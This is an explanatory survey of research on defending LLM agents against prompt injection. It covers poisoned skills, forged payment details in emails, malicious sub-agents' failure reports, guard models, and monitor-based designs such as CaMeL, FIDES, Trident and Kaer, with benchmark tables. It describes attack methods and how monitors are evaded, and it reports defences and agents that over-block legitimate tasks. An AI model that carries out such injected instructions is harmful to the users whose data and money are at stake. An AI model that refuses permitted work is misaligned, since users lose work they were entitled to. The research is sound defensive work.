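TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations from trusted and untrusted text. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to the same event. It equals 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

For example, suppose trusted text produces pattern A 95% of the time and pattern B 5% of the time, and untrusted text does the reverse. The probabilities of A differ by 0.9, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.9. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for B, which is wrong 5% of the time, matching the formula (1 − TV)/2. An agent that reads 20 passages would misjudge the source of one of them on average.

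The formula changes if one source is more common. If only one passage in 100 were untrusted, the best strategy in this example would be to call everything trusted. That would be wrong only 1% of the time, but it would miss every untrusted passage.

The formula is standard statistics, but it shows that some error is unavoidable only if the two distributions overlap. This is easy to show for single words at the model's input, because "the" starts out as the same vector whoever wrote it. But a model makes its decisions in later layers, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text, its position and any role tags. Pant, Lohani and Kumar assume that the distributions overlap in those layers but do not prove it.

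Pant and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the averaged representations of 300 passages from system prompts and 300 from user messages, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD was 0.61 at the input, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They interpret this as substantial overlap, but MMD, unlike total variation distance, doesn't measure overlap directly, and two distributions can have a small MMD without overlapping at all. The passages also differ in subject and style, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of the passages' source. Ye and colleagues' finding that probes misclassified user messages in tool tags as ordinary user text is more direct evidence that models confuse sources.

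A model has semantic-faithful control if its decisions, such as whether to use a tool or refuse a request, depend on what an untrusted text means and never on how the writer encoded that meaning. For example, adding a string of meaningless characters shouldn't turn a refusal into compliance. The paper's main theorem is that no mechanism working entirely inside the shared network can guarantee this property. Untrusted text enters the same computation as trusted text, the network can't perfectly recover where each piece of text came from, and developers can train on only finitely many of the endless ways to encode a message.

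This shows that finite training can't certify a model's behaviour on every encoding. The last step of the proof, that the model must therefore fail on some encoding, doesn't follow, because a model may behave correctly on inputs nobody tested. In the researchers' small experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five attacks, although the wording of their replies changed.

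The theorem doesn't apply to systems that enforce the separation by other means, such as separate networks for trusted and untrusted text or a policy engine outside the model. Wei and Xiong's monitor, for instance, checks each call against a signed grant and doesn't have to identify which words influenced the model.

The theorem also doesn't cover delegation. An agent that sent out the attendee list whenever an email asked for it, in any wording or encoding, would have perfect semantic-faithful control. Even if total variation distance were exactly 1, and the agent could therefore identify every sentence of the caterer's email as untrusted, it would still have to work out which of the caterer's requests to carry out.

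### When the malicious step is an ordinary operation

Users delegate most broadly when they install a skill, a package of instructions, reference files and scripts for a certain kind of task. They want the agent to follow what the skill's author wrote. In *SkillHarm*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 879 attacks on 71 skills. In 687 of them, the poisoned skill does its damage during the task in which the agent uses it. In the other 192, the first task appears harmless but changes the skill, which then does its damage when the agent uses it again.

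The researchers had a coding agent design the attacks and revise them whenever a detector flagged them. In one case, an agent had to compare staff records in a PDF with those in a spreadsheet. The poisoned skill standardised capitalisation in the text from the PDF but not in the text from the spreadsheet. Department names that had matched now looked different, so the agent's report listed changes that had never happened. The attack got past the detector without revision, since standardising text is a normal part of preparing data.

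Ning and colleagues conclude that no detector examining instructions or behaviour could flag such a step. This is true of the step on its own, but a checker that followed the whole calculation could detect that the skill treats the two sources differently, and anyone who checked the report against the original files would find the error. Neither check could show that somebody intended the error, because a careless programmer could easily have written the same skill.

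In a second case, the skill activated only if a presentation contained embedded spreadsheets. This condition was unremarkable because software often checks file types. But the skill then inserted a line of financial advice into a spreadsheet, which a reader might well notice.

The researchers also tested a guard model that reads the user's task, the skill and the history before each action and decides whether to block it. On a balanced set of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Terra missed few attacks but blocked many other runs, while Sonnet 5 blocked fewer runs and missed many more attacks:

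| Guard model and type of attack | Successful attacks missed | Other runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, damage in the same task | 4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, damage in a later task | 12% | 40% |
| Sonnet 5, damage in the same task | 36% | 26% |
| Sonnet 5, damage in a later task | 44% | 14% |

The last column covers runs in which the attack didn't succeed. Some of the blocks in those runs may have been justified, because an agent can begin to follow a malicious instruction and fail to complete it.

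Agents that refuse suspicious instructions face the same trade-off. Of the eight agents tested, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 was the hardest to attack. Same-task attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time against it and 86.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4. But Opus 4.7 completed 47.6% of user tasks with poisoned skills, compared with 61.4% with clean ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that it also rejected parts of the skills that it needed. Users of the other agents might not have noticed the attacks. Averaged over six agents, the user's own task also succeeded in about 48% of the runs in which a same-task attack succeeded.

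### Defences that stop legitimate replanning

In *AgentDyn* (February 2026), Li, Wen and colleagues measured how much useful work defences prevent when an agent has to replan. They wrote 60 user tasks in three settings (shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life) and combined them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. The tasks average 7.1 steps and about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

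In every task, the agent has to change its plan after reading something and follow at least one third-party instruction. A bank may refuse a payment over $500 until the agent enters a code from the user's inbox. GitHub may return a conflict message with instructions to fetch the latest version first. In other tasks, a friend or colleague emails a list of things to do, as the caterer does.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool result, and Spotlighting marks untrusted text with delimiters. Tool Filter chooses the permitted tools at the start, while Progent has a model write rules about tool calls and update them as the agent works. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside content.

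| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
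| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

The defences that kept attack success below 5% also prevented much or all of the useful work. CaMeL completed no tasks because its program can't include a step that the agent learns about later. Tool Filter removed tools that looked irrelevant at first but turned out to be necessary. Progent had trouble assigning permissions among more than 30 tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything. DRIFT can add steps to its plan, which helped, but it still lost almost half of the undefended agent's benign utility.

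The ProtectAI filter's score of zero is less surprising given how long the tasks are. In Liu's tests, it flagged about 30% of harmless AgentDojo tool results. If it flagged each result independently at that rate, only about 8% of seven-step tasks would finish without a false alarm (0.7⁷). AgentDyn's tool results also contain more text that looks like an instruction than AgentDojo's do. Prompt Guard 2 seldom interfered when there was no attack, but when it detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including anything the agent needed.

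These results are better evidence about lost utility than about security. All the main attacks used one fixed template, which labels the attacker's instruction as an important message. Li and colleagues chose older models for the main comparison because developers had probably trained newer ones on that template. Without any defence, the template succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.9% of the time, and attacks written for the AgentDyn tasks succeeded 3.0% of the time. The newer model still lost utility, completing 71.7% of the tasks without a defence and none with CaMeL, Tool Filter or ProtectAI.

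The researchers also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents often stopped to ask when something unexpected came up. This made the runs easier to score but removed an option a real agent would have. Asking is often the sensible response to an instruction that may not be legitimate, and DRIFT relies on it when its validator rejects a call. The test doesn't measure how well a defence that asks would work with a cooperative user.

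Hao Li, the lead author, also led the work on DRIFT, which completed more benign tasks than Tool Filter, Progent and CaMeL with all four main models. Researchers often know how to get the best out of their own system. But Li also led the work on PIGuard, which did badly, so there is no sign of simple favouritism.

AgentDyn consists entirely of tasks that require replanning, so its averages don't show how much a defence would hinder an agent in a normal working day. By the researchers' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, meaning that the agent can't predict the sequence of tool calls from the request. A request to pay the bill in a named file doesn't qualify, because the agent can predict that it will read the file and then send money.

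That count would be higher if the definition of data dependence also included tasks in which the content supplies the payee or the amount. The narrower definition suits a study of whether a fixed plan can complete the task. It is less useful for judging risk, because an attacker who changes the account number in the bill can steal the money without altering the sequence of calls.

### Attacks that tamper with the task itself

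Zhang and colleagues released a benchmark of such attacks in November 2026. It has 90 cases in which the agent works as a company's assistant, maintains an open-source project or settles disputes between buyers and sellers. The attacker has a normal role in that setting, such as vendor or buyer, and can write only what someone in that role could write. The attack changes a decision that the user's task already requires, such as the size of a refund, and usually adds no new task.

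For each case, the researchers wrote attacks that give different reasons for the same harmful result. In the refund dispute, the buyer's text can target six parts of the agent's decision:

- **Objective:** it asks for the larger refund directly.
- **Rule:** it cites a policy of adding repair costs to refunds for damaged items.
- **Consequence:** it warns that a smaller refund will lead to a chargeback.
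- **Available actions:** it claims that the system can't process a smaller amount.
- **Observation:** it explains that the displayed refund leaves out a repair allowance.
- **State:** it states that the authorised total is the larger amount.

They also combined several reasons in one compound attack per case, which brought the total to 1,433 attacks. They ran these on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, and tested seven defences. The "DRIFT isolator" is DRIFT's text filter on its own. ARGUS permits a call that changes something only if the request, or content it doesn't classify as suspicious, supports that call. The results are averages over the five models.

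| Defence | All attacks | Objective attacks | Observation attacks | State attacks | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT isolator | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Full DRIFT | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
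| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent's rules prevented about a fifth of the legitimate work but hardly any attacks. DRIFT's plan and argument checks also reduced the number of tasks completed, without adding protection beyond its text filter. Both systems mainly check for unexpected tool calls, but these attacks use the expected ones. In a closer analysis of two models, agents protected by full DRIFT or Progent attempted 173 calls containing the attacker's change. The defences blocked 11 of them, all through checks on the arguments rather than on which tool the agent had called.

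With the same two models, the DRIFT isolator completely removed 78 to 85% of the attacks on the objective but only 26 to 34% of the attacks that used false statements to target observations and state. The gap remained after the researchers rewrote the attacks to look less suspicious to a separate detector. A sentence about what a number means looks like ordinary evidence, which the agent needs to do the task.

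The cases are easier than the caterer's email in one respect, because each request names the source that settles the matter, so a careful agent always has the information to reject the attack. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted, they cited that source about 99% of the time. In the caterer example, the user named no source for the account number and set no limit on what the caterer could ask for, so an agent would have less information for recognizing an attack.

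### Can a model learn the difference?

Training the agent's own model to resist injections might avoid both errors, since the model needn't block a whole class of tools or texts. Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained this way, had one of the better balances of security and utility in the AgentDyn tests. It completed 55% of the benign tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time. But its undefended base model completed only 10% of the benign tasks, and security training alone can hardly explain that difference. Later work also found that stronger attacks succeed against this type of model.

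Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, an October paper, trace part of the weakness to the training objective. The older method shows a model an input with an injection, *x*′, along with a secure answer *y*ₛ and an answer *y*ₐ that obeys the attacker. It rewards the model for preferring *y*ₛ, measured against the preference of the original model for the same input. The original model is easy to fool, so even a slight improvement on it looks good. SecPO instead measures against the original model's preference for the clean input *x*, without the injection. If π is the model in training and π₀ the original, the loss is

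*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*ₛ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*ₛ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*ₐ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*ₐ | *x*)] )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The change gives the most weight to examples in which the injection had influenced the original model.

The researchers also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacking model made up to 240 attempts to fool the current version of a Llama 3.1 8B model, and they kept the best one. They then reused these attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The results for the larger model were:

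| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign training | SecPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, benign utility | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| AgentDyn, fixed attacks | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per case | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, 1,838 fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The SecPO model completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, as many as the original model. This is strong evidence that an agent can resist injections and still replan. DTaP, a set of simulated workplaces with harder injections, includes 481 attacks close in subject to the user's task. These attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against the SecPO model and 58.8% of the time against the original.

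But the attacks on AgentDyn used fixed text. Chen and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks, which revise the text after each failure, on AgentDojo and a set of simple instruction-following tasks, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker adapts to a task that depends on content the agent reads. In their AgentDyn example of replanning, the user asks the agent to check the rating of a pair of shoes and buy another pair if the rating is below 4.0. The agent has to read the rating to choose what to do, but the user has already supplied the rule for choosing.

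Chen and colleagues also assume that the software correctly labels every input as trusted or untrusted. Their definition of the problem excludes cases where the agent should follow instructions in untrusted data that agree with the user's request, and they describe following such instructions reliably as an open problem. The caterer task is one of these cases. Many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, and the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks.

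*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) examines how earlier training methods damage legitimate replanning. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password without further help. The service sends a verification code that the agent can retrieve with its tools. The original model retrieves the code and completes the change, but the trained model stops and asks the user for the code. The researchers suggest that training had punished the model for following injected instructions in tool results and had seldom rewarded it for following legitimate ones.

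RAISED tries to correct this imbalance. The original model invents tasks in which it has to act on guidance from a tool, solves them, and writes injections to place in the tool results. A copy then trains on both the clean and the injected versions, learning in both cases to reproduce the next-token probabilities the original model gave without the injection.

On AgentDyn, RAISED cut attack success for Gemma 4 12B from 53.4% to 1.6%, while benign utility fell from 61.7% to 60.0%. An improved version of SecAlign cut attack success to 1.0% but reduced utility to 45.6%. For Nemotron 3 Nano, RAISED cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.9% and left utility at 25.0%.

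Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. The model that wrote the training injections wasn't given the user's request, so it was unlikely to write one that fits the task as closely as the request for the attendee list. Because RAISED preserves the original model's behaviour on clean inputs, a model that would pay any account named in a supplier's email will probably keep doing so.

Both methods depend on knowing the clean version of an input. In training, the researchers know it because they added the injection themselves. The clean version of the email with the new bank details omits that line if a thief wrote it and keeps it if the caterer did. The same email would then appear in the training data with two different correct responses, and a model could learn at most how often each one is right.

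## Can an agent replan safely without judging every change?

When the same email can call for two different responses, no detector will always choose the right one. A defender can instead limit what any email can do to the plan, whoever wrote it. These limits hold no matter how convincing the attacker's text is, but they may stop the agent from doing work that only the email describes.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

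CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program of tool calls. A quarantined model then reads emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs, such as the amount on an invoice, but it can't alter the program. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), CaMeL also tags each value with its source and permitted recipients, and each tool has a policy that checks these tags.

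Untrusted text can't add a step to such a program, but Xiang and colleagues point out that it may still determine which of the program's existing branches the agent takes. They also criticise CaMeL's payment rule for AgentDojo, which requires the recipient to come from the user's own words. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a certain sender, and the account number is in the attached invoice, the rule blocks the payment.

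*Trident* tested this design on ReplanInject, where part of the plan depends on outside content in nearly every task. With GPT-4.1, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 7.4% of tasks when there was no attack. It completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs with and without attacks. In another 574, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In 377 more, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed.

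Much of the loss therefore came from the policies, which CaMeL's developers had written for AgentDojo. Policies written for these tasks might have blocked fewer of them, but changing the policies can't add a step that is missing from the program.

### Labelling the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the planner choose its steps as it goes but tracks the information behind each choice. Every piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (who may read it). Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data carries the restrictions of all of them. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dee may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a text that combines them.

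The software checks these labels before each tool call. An action with consequences, such as a payment, has to be based on trusted information, and a message can go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it.

Applied naively, these rules would soon stop the agent from acting. Once the planner has read one outside email, all its later decisions depend on untrusted text, even decisions to do what the user asked. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner has an isolated model summarise the emails in one variable, receives the summary as a second variable, and uses that variable as the message text. The emails determine what the message contains, but not whether the agent sends it or to whom.

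Sometimes the planner needs information about a variable's contents to choose the next step. It can query the isolated model and restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES adds the format to the answer's label, so a policy can accept a one-bit answer from an untrusted email but reject free text from the same email.

With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. Practical attacks still worked with the checks off, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself.

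Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data were. *Trident* reports that only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent by this definition. FIDES did much worse on ReplanInject, completing 4.4% of unattacked tasks with GPT-4.1, because its planner usually has to read the content there before it can choose the next call.

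### Letting the rules change

Progent gives the planner more freedom. The planner reads tool results directly, while a second model uses the user's request to write rules about which calls are permitted. The second model updates these rules as results arrive, so an agent that discovers a new step can get permission for it. But because this model also reads the tool results, an injection can cause it to permit the attacker's call. When every update was approved, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0 to 41.8% of ReplanInject runs, depending on the model.

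Xiang and colleagues argued in March 2026 that agents need both replanning and changeable rules, but that the process for changing the rules must be protected. In one of their examples, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and fix it. The agent starts with permission to read the source code and run tests. It then discovers that the crash happens only in production and the evidence is in a log it isn't allowed to open. Until it has read the log, it can't tell which other files it will need. The developer could have covered all of these files at the start only by granting access to nearly everything.

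They accept that a model must make some of these decisions, because fixed rules can't determine whether a new step makes sense for the task. They propose restricting what that model reads and what it can decide. For example, it could compare the current plan with the proposed change without reading the web page that prompted the change. A model could also write a check before the agent opens a page. To find a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the check might accept only a number from the correct cell of a table. When a request is ambiguous, such as one to summarise all "urgent" emails, the user has to say what it means.

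This was a position paper without experiments, and it leaves a gap because a proposed change can itself contain something the attacker chose, such as a new address to contact. A judge that sees only the change may therefore still be evaluating content from the attacker. Two systems from November 2026, Trident and Kaer, enforce more of the restriction in software.

### Three models and a monitor

Trident gives planning, reading and rule-writing to separate language models:

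- The planner chooses the actions but never reads raw untrusted text.
- The data model reads that text but has no tools, and it starts afresh for every question.
- The policy model writes the rules from the user's request, the tool definitions and the administrator's general policy. It never learns what the planner proposes or what the tools return.

A reference monitor, which is ordinary software, checks everything these models produce. The security guarantees depend on the monitor, the administrator's policy and the tools' descriptions of which data they read and change, but not on any of the models behaving well.

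When a tool returns an email, the monitor stores the text and gives the planner a sealed handle, a name such as *h*0 that reveals the source but not the contents or their length. The planner can use a handle as an argument where the policy allows it, for example as the body of a message. To learn something about the contents, the planner sends the data model a question with an answer format. It sees the answer only if the format has a limited set of values, such as yes or no, one of several categories, or a number up to some maximum. For amounts, addresses and drafted text, the planner receives only handles.

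Each answer the planner receives uses part of an influence budget β, measured in bits. An answer with *n* possible values uses log₂ *n* bits, whichever value is returned. A separate feedback budget σ covers the information the planner gets from whether a question or tool call succeeds. Each such result uses one bit if untrusted content could have affected it.

*Trident* includes a run in which a user asks an agent to compare two offers for meeting equipment, choose the cheapest that will arrive by a deadline, and pay the supplier using its usual account, as shown in the transaction history. Only the first supplier can deliver in time, but an attacker has added a note to its offer claiming that it now uses another account.

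| What the planner does | What it learns | Charge to β |
|---|---|---|
| Opens both offers | Nothing, because the text is sealed | 0 |
| Asks whether the first offer meets the deadline, and has its price, payment date, reference and supplier extracted | Yes; the extracted values stay sealed | 1 bit |
| Does the same for the second offer | No; the extracted values stay sealed | 1 bit |
| Lists recent transactions | Six past payments with their accounts, amounts and dates | 0 |
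| Asks which of the six went to the first supplier | The third | 2.8 bits |
| Pays the sealed price to the account used in that transaction | The payment went through, and the number of records in the bank's reply | 6 bits |

The fifth deduction is log₂ 7 bits, because the data model could return any of the six or report no match, which makes seven possible outputs. The statuses of the three questions and the payment use four more bits, which are deducted from σ instead.

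The data model read the attacker's note, but it could pass the planner only a yes or no about the offer, so the payment went to the right account. However, sealing the values doesn't make them true. Someone able to edit the offer could also have raised the price, and the agent would have paid it without the planner seeing the number, unless the price exceeded a limit in the policy.

Each system faced the same attack three times. The undefended agent paid the attacker every time, and Progent did so twice, after changing its rules. CaMeL never completed the task, and FIDES completed it only when it could ask the user for approval. Trident paid the supplier all three times and asked for one approval in each of two runs.

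### Rules with a blank to fill in

Trident's rules have three layers. The administrator writes a root policy that applies to every task, and neither the agent nor the user can override it. For each task, the policy model writes a narrower ceiling and a set of starting rules that stay within it. Each layer is a security automaton, so it can limit the order and number of calls, for example by allowing only one payment.

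Some rules can't be completed until data is available. For the caterer's invoice, the company knows in advance that it wants to pay a vendor on file, but not which one. Trident handles this with a policy template, a rule with a parameter that the monitor fills in later. The payment template allows one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, where θ must come from a vendor record. The policy model chooses this template before anyone reads the email, and it can tighten the template but not loosen it. When the agent looks up the caterer, the monitor copies the account from the vendor record into the rule.

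At the start of the task, the monitor also checks every value that could fill the blank. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* can allow, the starting rules *P*₀ and each completed template *R*(θ) must satisfy

*A*(*P*₀) ⊆ *A*(*P*ceiling) ⊆ *A*(*P*root)

*A*(*R*(θ)) ⊆ *A*(*P*ceiling) for every permitted θ

Filling in a template can therefore activate only permissions that have already passed the check. The caterer's email can influence which vendor the agent looks up, but it can't supply the account. A call that uses the attacker's bank details breaks this rule, and a call that sends the attendee list to the outside address breaks the rules about recipients. Both calls also violate the root policy, so the monitor refuses them without asking the user.

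Because an administrator restricted payments to accounts on file, Trident blocks a payment that most of the detectors would probably have allowed. Trident doesn't determine whether the caterer changed banks, so it would also block a genuine new account until somebody updated the vendor record through a trusted process. The amount is less secure because no trusted record contains it, so a false amount below $5,000 would satisfy the template.

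If the root policy allows a call but the task's rules don't, the monitor approves it when all its inputs are trusted and otherwise asks the user. The approval screen shows the exact call and marks the untrusted arguments, and approval lets that call through once. The user can also request a new rule, such as permission for further payments to one vendor. The policy model drafts the rule from the user's words, the monitor checks it against the root policy, and the user confirms the result. The monitor reports to the planner only whether its call went through, so an attacker can't use the planner to argue with the user.

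### How much the bound guarantees

The budgets lead to a bound on the attacker's influence. Suppose the planner receives a series of answers with *n*₁, *n*₂, … possible values. The number of different series is at most

*n*₁ × *n*₂ × … = 2^(log₂ *n*₁ + log₂ *n*₂ + …) ≤ 2^(β+σ)

If the user's request, the user's approval decisions and the models' random choices are fixed, two runs can differ only after the planner has received different answers. Whatever the attacker writes, there are at most 2^(β+σ) possible observable traces, which are records of what the planner proposed, what the monitor replied and which calls went through. When the budgets β and σ are both zero, there is only one possible trace, so the attacker can't change the plan. The researchers proved this and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

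The bound is very loose for useful tasks. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Budgets just large enough for those figures would total 24 to 36 bits, allowing 17 million to 69 billion traces. One wrong trace is enough to cause harm, because a single false yes-or-no answer can lead the agent to a damaging action if the policy permits it.

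The bound also doesn't cover the contents of the handles. Two runs that send different sealed messages to the same person have the same observable trace. The bound doesn't limit what outsiders learn about the user either, so an agent that accepts a meeting still reveals when the user is free.

In the main experiments, the budgets were too large to stop anything, and *Trident* credits the results to sealing, the policies and user review. The researchers estimated the effect of tighter budgets by replaying the recorded runs with each budget capped at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and the attack success rate with every request approved fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other three models, the cap reduced attack success to between 0.5% and 1.8% but lowered utility by 8 to 15 percentage points. These are rough estimates, because a planner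 told that its budget was running out might have asked fewer questions.

### Results on ReplanInject

The researchers wrote two attacker goals for each of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, and wrote each goal in four styles: a natural continuation of the document, a forged system notice, a fake error with instructions for fixing it, and a request to change the agent's policy. This gives 360 attacked runs per repetition. They ran three repetitions and calculated attack success both with a user who approved everything and with an ideal reviewer who rejected every request that showed the target of the attacker's call, such as the attacker's account. A real user would fall somewhere in between.

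Each cell gives the result for GPT-4.1 and then for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success, everything approved | Attack success, ideal reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2%, 58.9% | 68.1%, 12.9% | No approvals |
| CaMeL | 9.8%, 8.8% | 0%, 0% | No approvals |
| Progent | 35.4%, 55.7% | 33.1%, 7.0% | 11.9%, 5.8% |
| FIDES | 5.1%, 3.3% | 0.1%, 0% | No approvals |
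| FIDES with approvals | 36.6%, 75.2% | 6.5%, 6.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Trident | 54.2%, 64.4% | 4.1%, 3.4% | 0%, 0% |

Trident completed 54 to 74% of ReplanInject tasks under attack across the four models in the study. When everything was approved, attacks succeeded at most 4.8% of the time. With the ideal reviewer, no attacks succeeded.

Sealing worked as intended. The injections had a median length of 428 characters, and the undefended agent's model typically received at least 376 characters of an injection. Trident's planner never received a piece of an injection longer than 46 characters, and every piece of 24 characters or more also appeared in an unattacked run or in the planner's own proposals.

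Even without an attack, Trident with GPT-4.1 completed only 60.7% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the undefended agent. Hiding text was the direct cause of only one of the 48 failed runs that the researchers read, in which the planner needed something it wasn't allowed to see. Each run cost between $0.10 and $0.24, and with GPT-4.1 Trident was 3.8 times as expensive as Progent.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident. The difference came from 18 tasks in which the content determined which actions to take; on the other 27, FIDES completed 88.6% and Trident 89.5%. FIDES asked for approval about twice per run on those 18 tasks. In 90% of all its Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs, its planner also read free text derived from untrusted data. After that, the user's review was the only check left. If the user would approve at most one request per run, Trident completed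 slightly more tasks than FIDES (57.3% against 54.7%).

Attacks designed for Trident did somewhat better than the standard ones. The strongest presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had requested, so the approval screen showed an action the user expected. It succeeded in 10.0% of runs when every request was approved and in none with the ideal reviewer. But the attack was designed to fool reviewers who make mistakes, so the result with the ideal reviewer is weak evidence about real users.

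The researchers also replaced their handwritten root policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and let the task's rules or the user decide on every change. With GPT-4.1, Trident still completed 52.5% of attacked tasks, and attack success when every request was approved rose only from 4.1% to 5.8%. On this benchmark, then, careful root policies mainly reduce the number of decisions the user has to make.

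### When the user delegates everything

On the three ReplanInject tasks that depend fully on content, Trident lost the most utility under attack. When the user approved everything, 10 to 20 of the 72 attacked runs per model succeeded (13.9 to 27.8%), so the exact rates could change a good deal with more tasks.

Sealing doesn't help here, because the data model's output can accurately describe the email and still contain the attacker's request. The same problem affects less extreme requests. Of the 175 successful attacks on Trident across the four models, 148 occurred in tasks where the content determined which actions to take.

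Trident therefore shifts the judgement to the administrator, who decides in advance which actions can ever be acceptable, and to the user, who decides on the unusual calls that remain. This is often an improvement, because it is easier for a person to judge one exact payment than for a model to judge a whole email. However, Trident keeps attackers out of fully dependent tasks only if the user checks those calls carefully.

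### Replanning after another agent reports a failure

Trident's planner gets its information from a model with no permissions. In many systems, the planner instead relies on other agents, which have tools and may be malicious. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a central orchestrator assigns subtasks to such agents and changes the plan when an agent fails. The failed agent usually has the best information about what went wrong, but its explanation can contain an injection. In the paper's example, a malicious coding agent reports that running a certain script can produce the missing data, and the planner adds that step. The script sends secret access keys to an outsider.

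Kaer lets the agent choose reasons only from a fixed list of 13 conditions, such as a missing input, a refused connection, an ambiguous instruction or information the agent couldn't find. The software itself reports one of them, a failure to reply in time. The agent can report any combination of the other 12, which is about 12 bits per failure in Trident's units. The planner receives the chosen conditions with some suggested repairs, and nothing else the agent wrote. Kaer doesn't keep a running total in bits, but it limits how many failures it will repair in one task.

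The planner then builds a repair from seven operations. It can run a subtask again, change the subtask's instruction, permissions or agent, add or remove a subtask, or change which earlier outputs a subtask receives. A language model chooses the operations and writes any new instructions, and software applies the operations only to the unfinished part of the plan. Mallick and colleagues call the operations deterministic, but this describes only how the software applies them.

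Before the new plan takes effect, the orchestrator checks four conditions for every subtask:

- The assigned agent offers the capabilities that the subtask uses.
- The user's policy allows those capabilities, or the user has authorised an exception.
- The agent may receive the earlier outputs that the plan gives it.
- A later subtask uses its output, unless it is the last one.

During execution, a gateway blocks any tool the current subtask isn't permitted to use. It doesn't inspect a tool's arguments, so an agent with permission to run scripts can still run a harmful one.

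### Kaer, ControlValve and Magentic-One

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark called Cintra to test replanning specifically. It has 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during the work. For example, a shop's website limits the number of requests, or a revenue figure is on a web page that the plan doesn't mention. The benchmark also has 14 attacker goals, from stealing files to ending the task early, and 164 workable combinations of task and goal. In each attack, the agent that reads files is malicious. The researchers ran every combination five times, which gave 820 attacked runs for each system and model, plus 70 without an attack.

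They compared Kaer with two other systems. Magentic-One reads every agent's reply and replans freely, with no defence. ControlValve adds two checks to Magentic-One, both written before the task starts: a grammar that sets the permitted order of agents, and rules about what the orchestrator may tell them. The "free text" version of Kaer lets an agent that fails explain why in its own words. The security score is the share of attacks that failed. Each cell gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in that order.

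| System | Security score | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3%, 88.0%, 79.9% | 64.3%, 65.7%, 41.4% |
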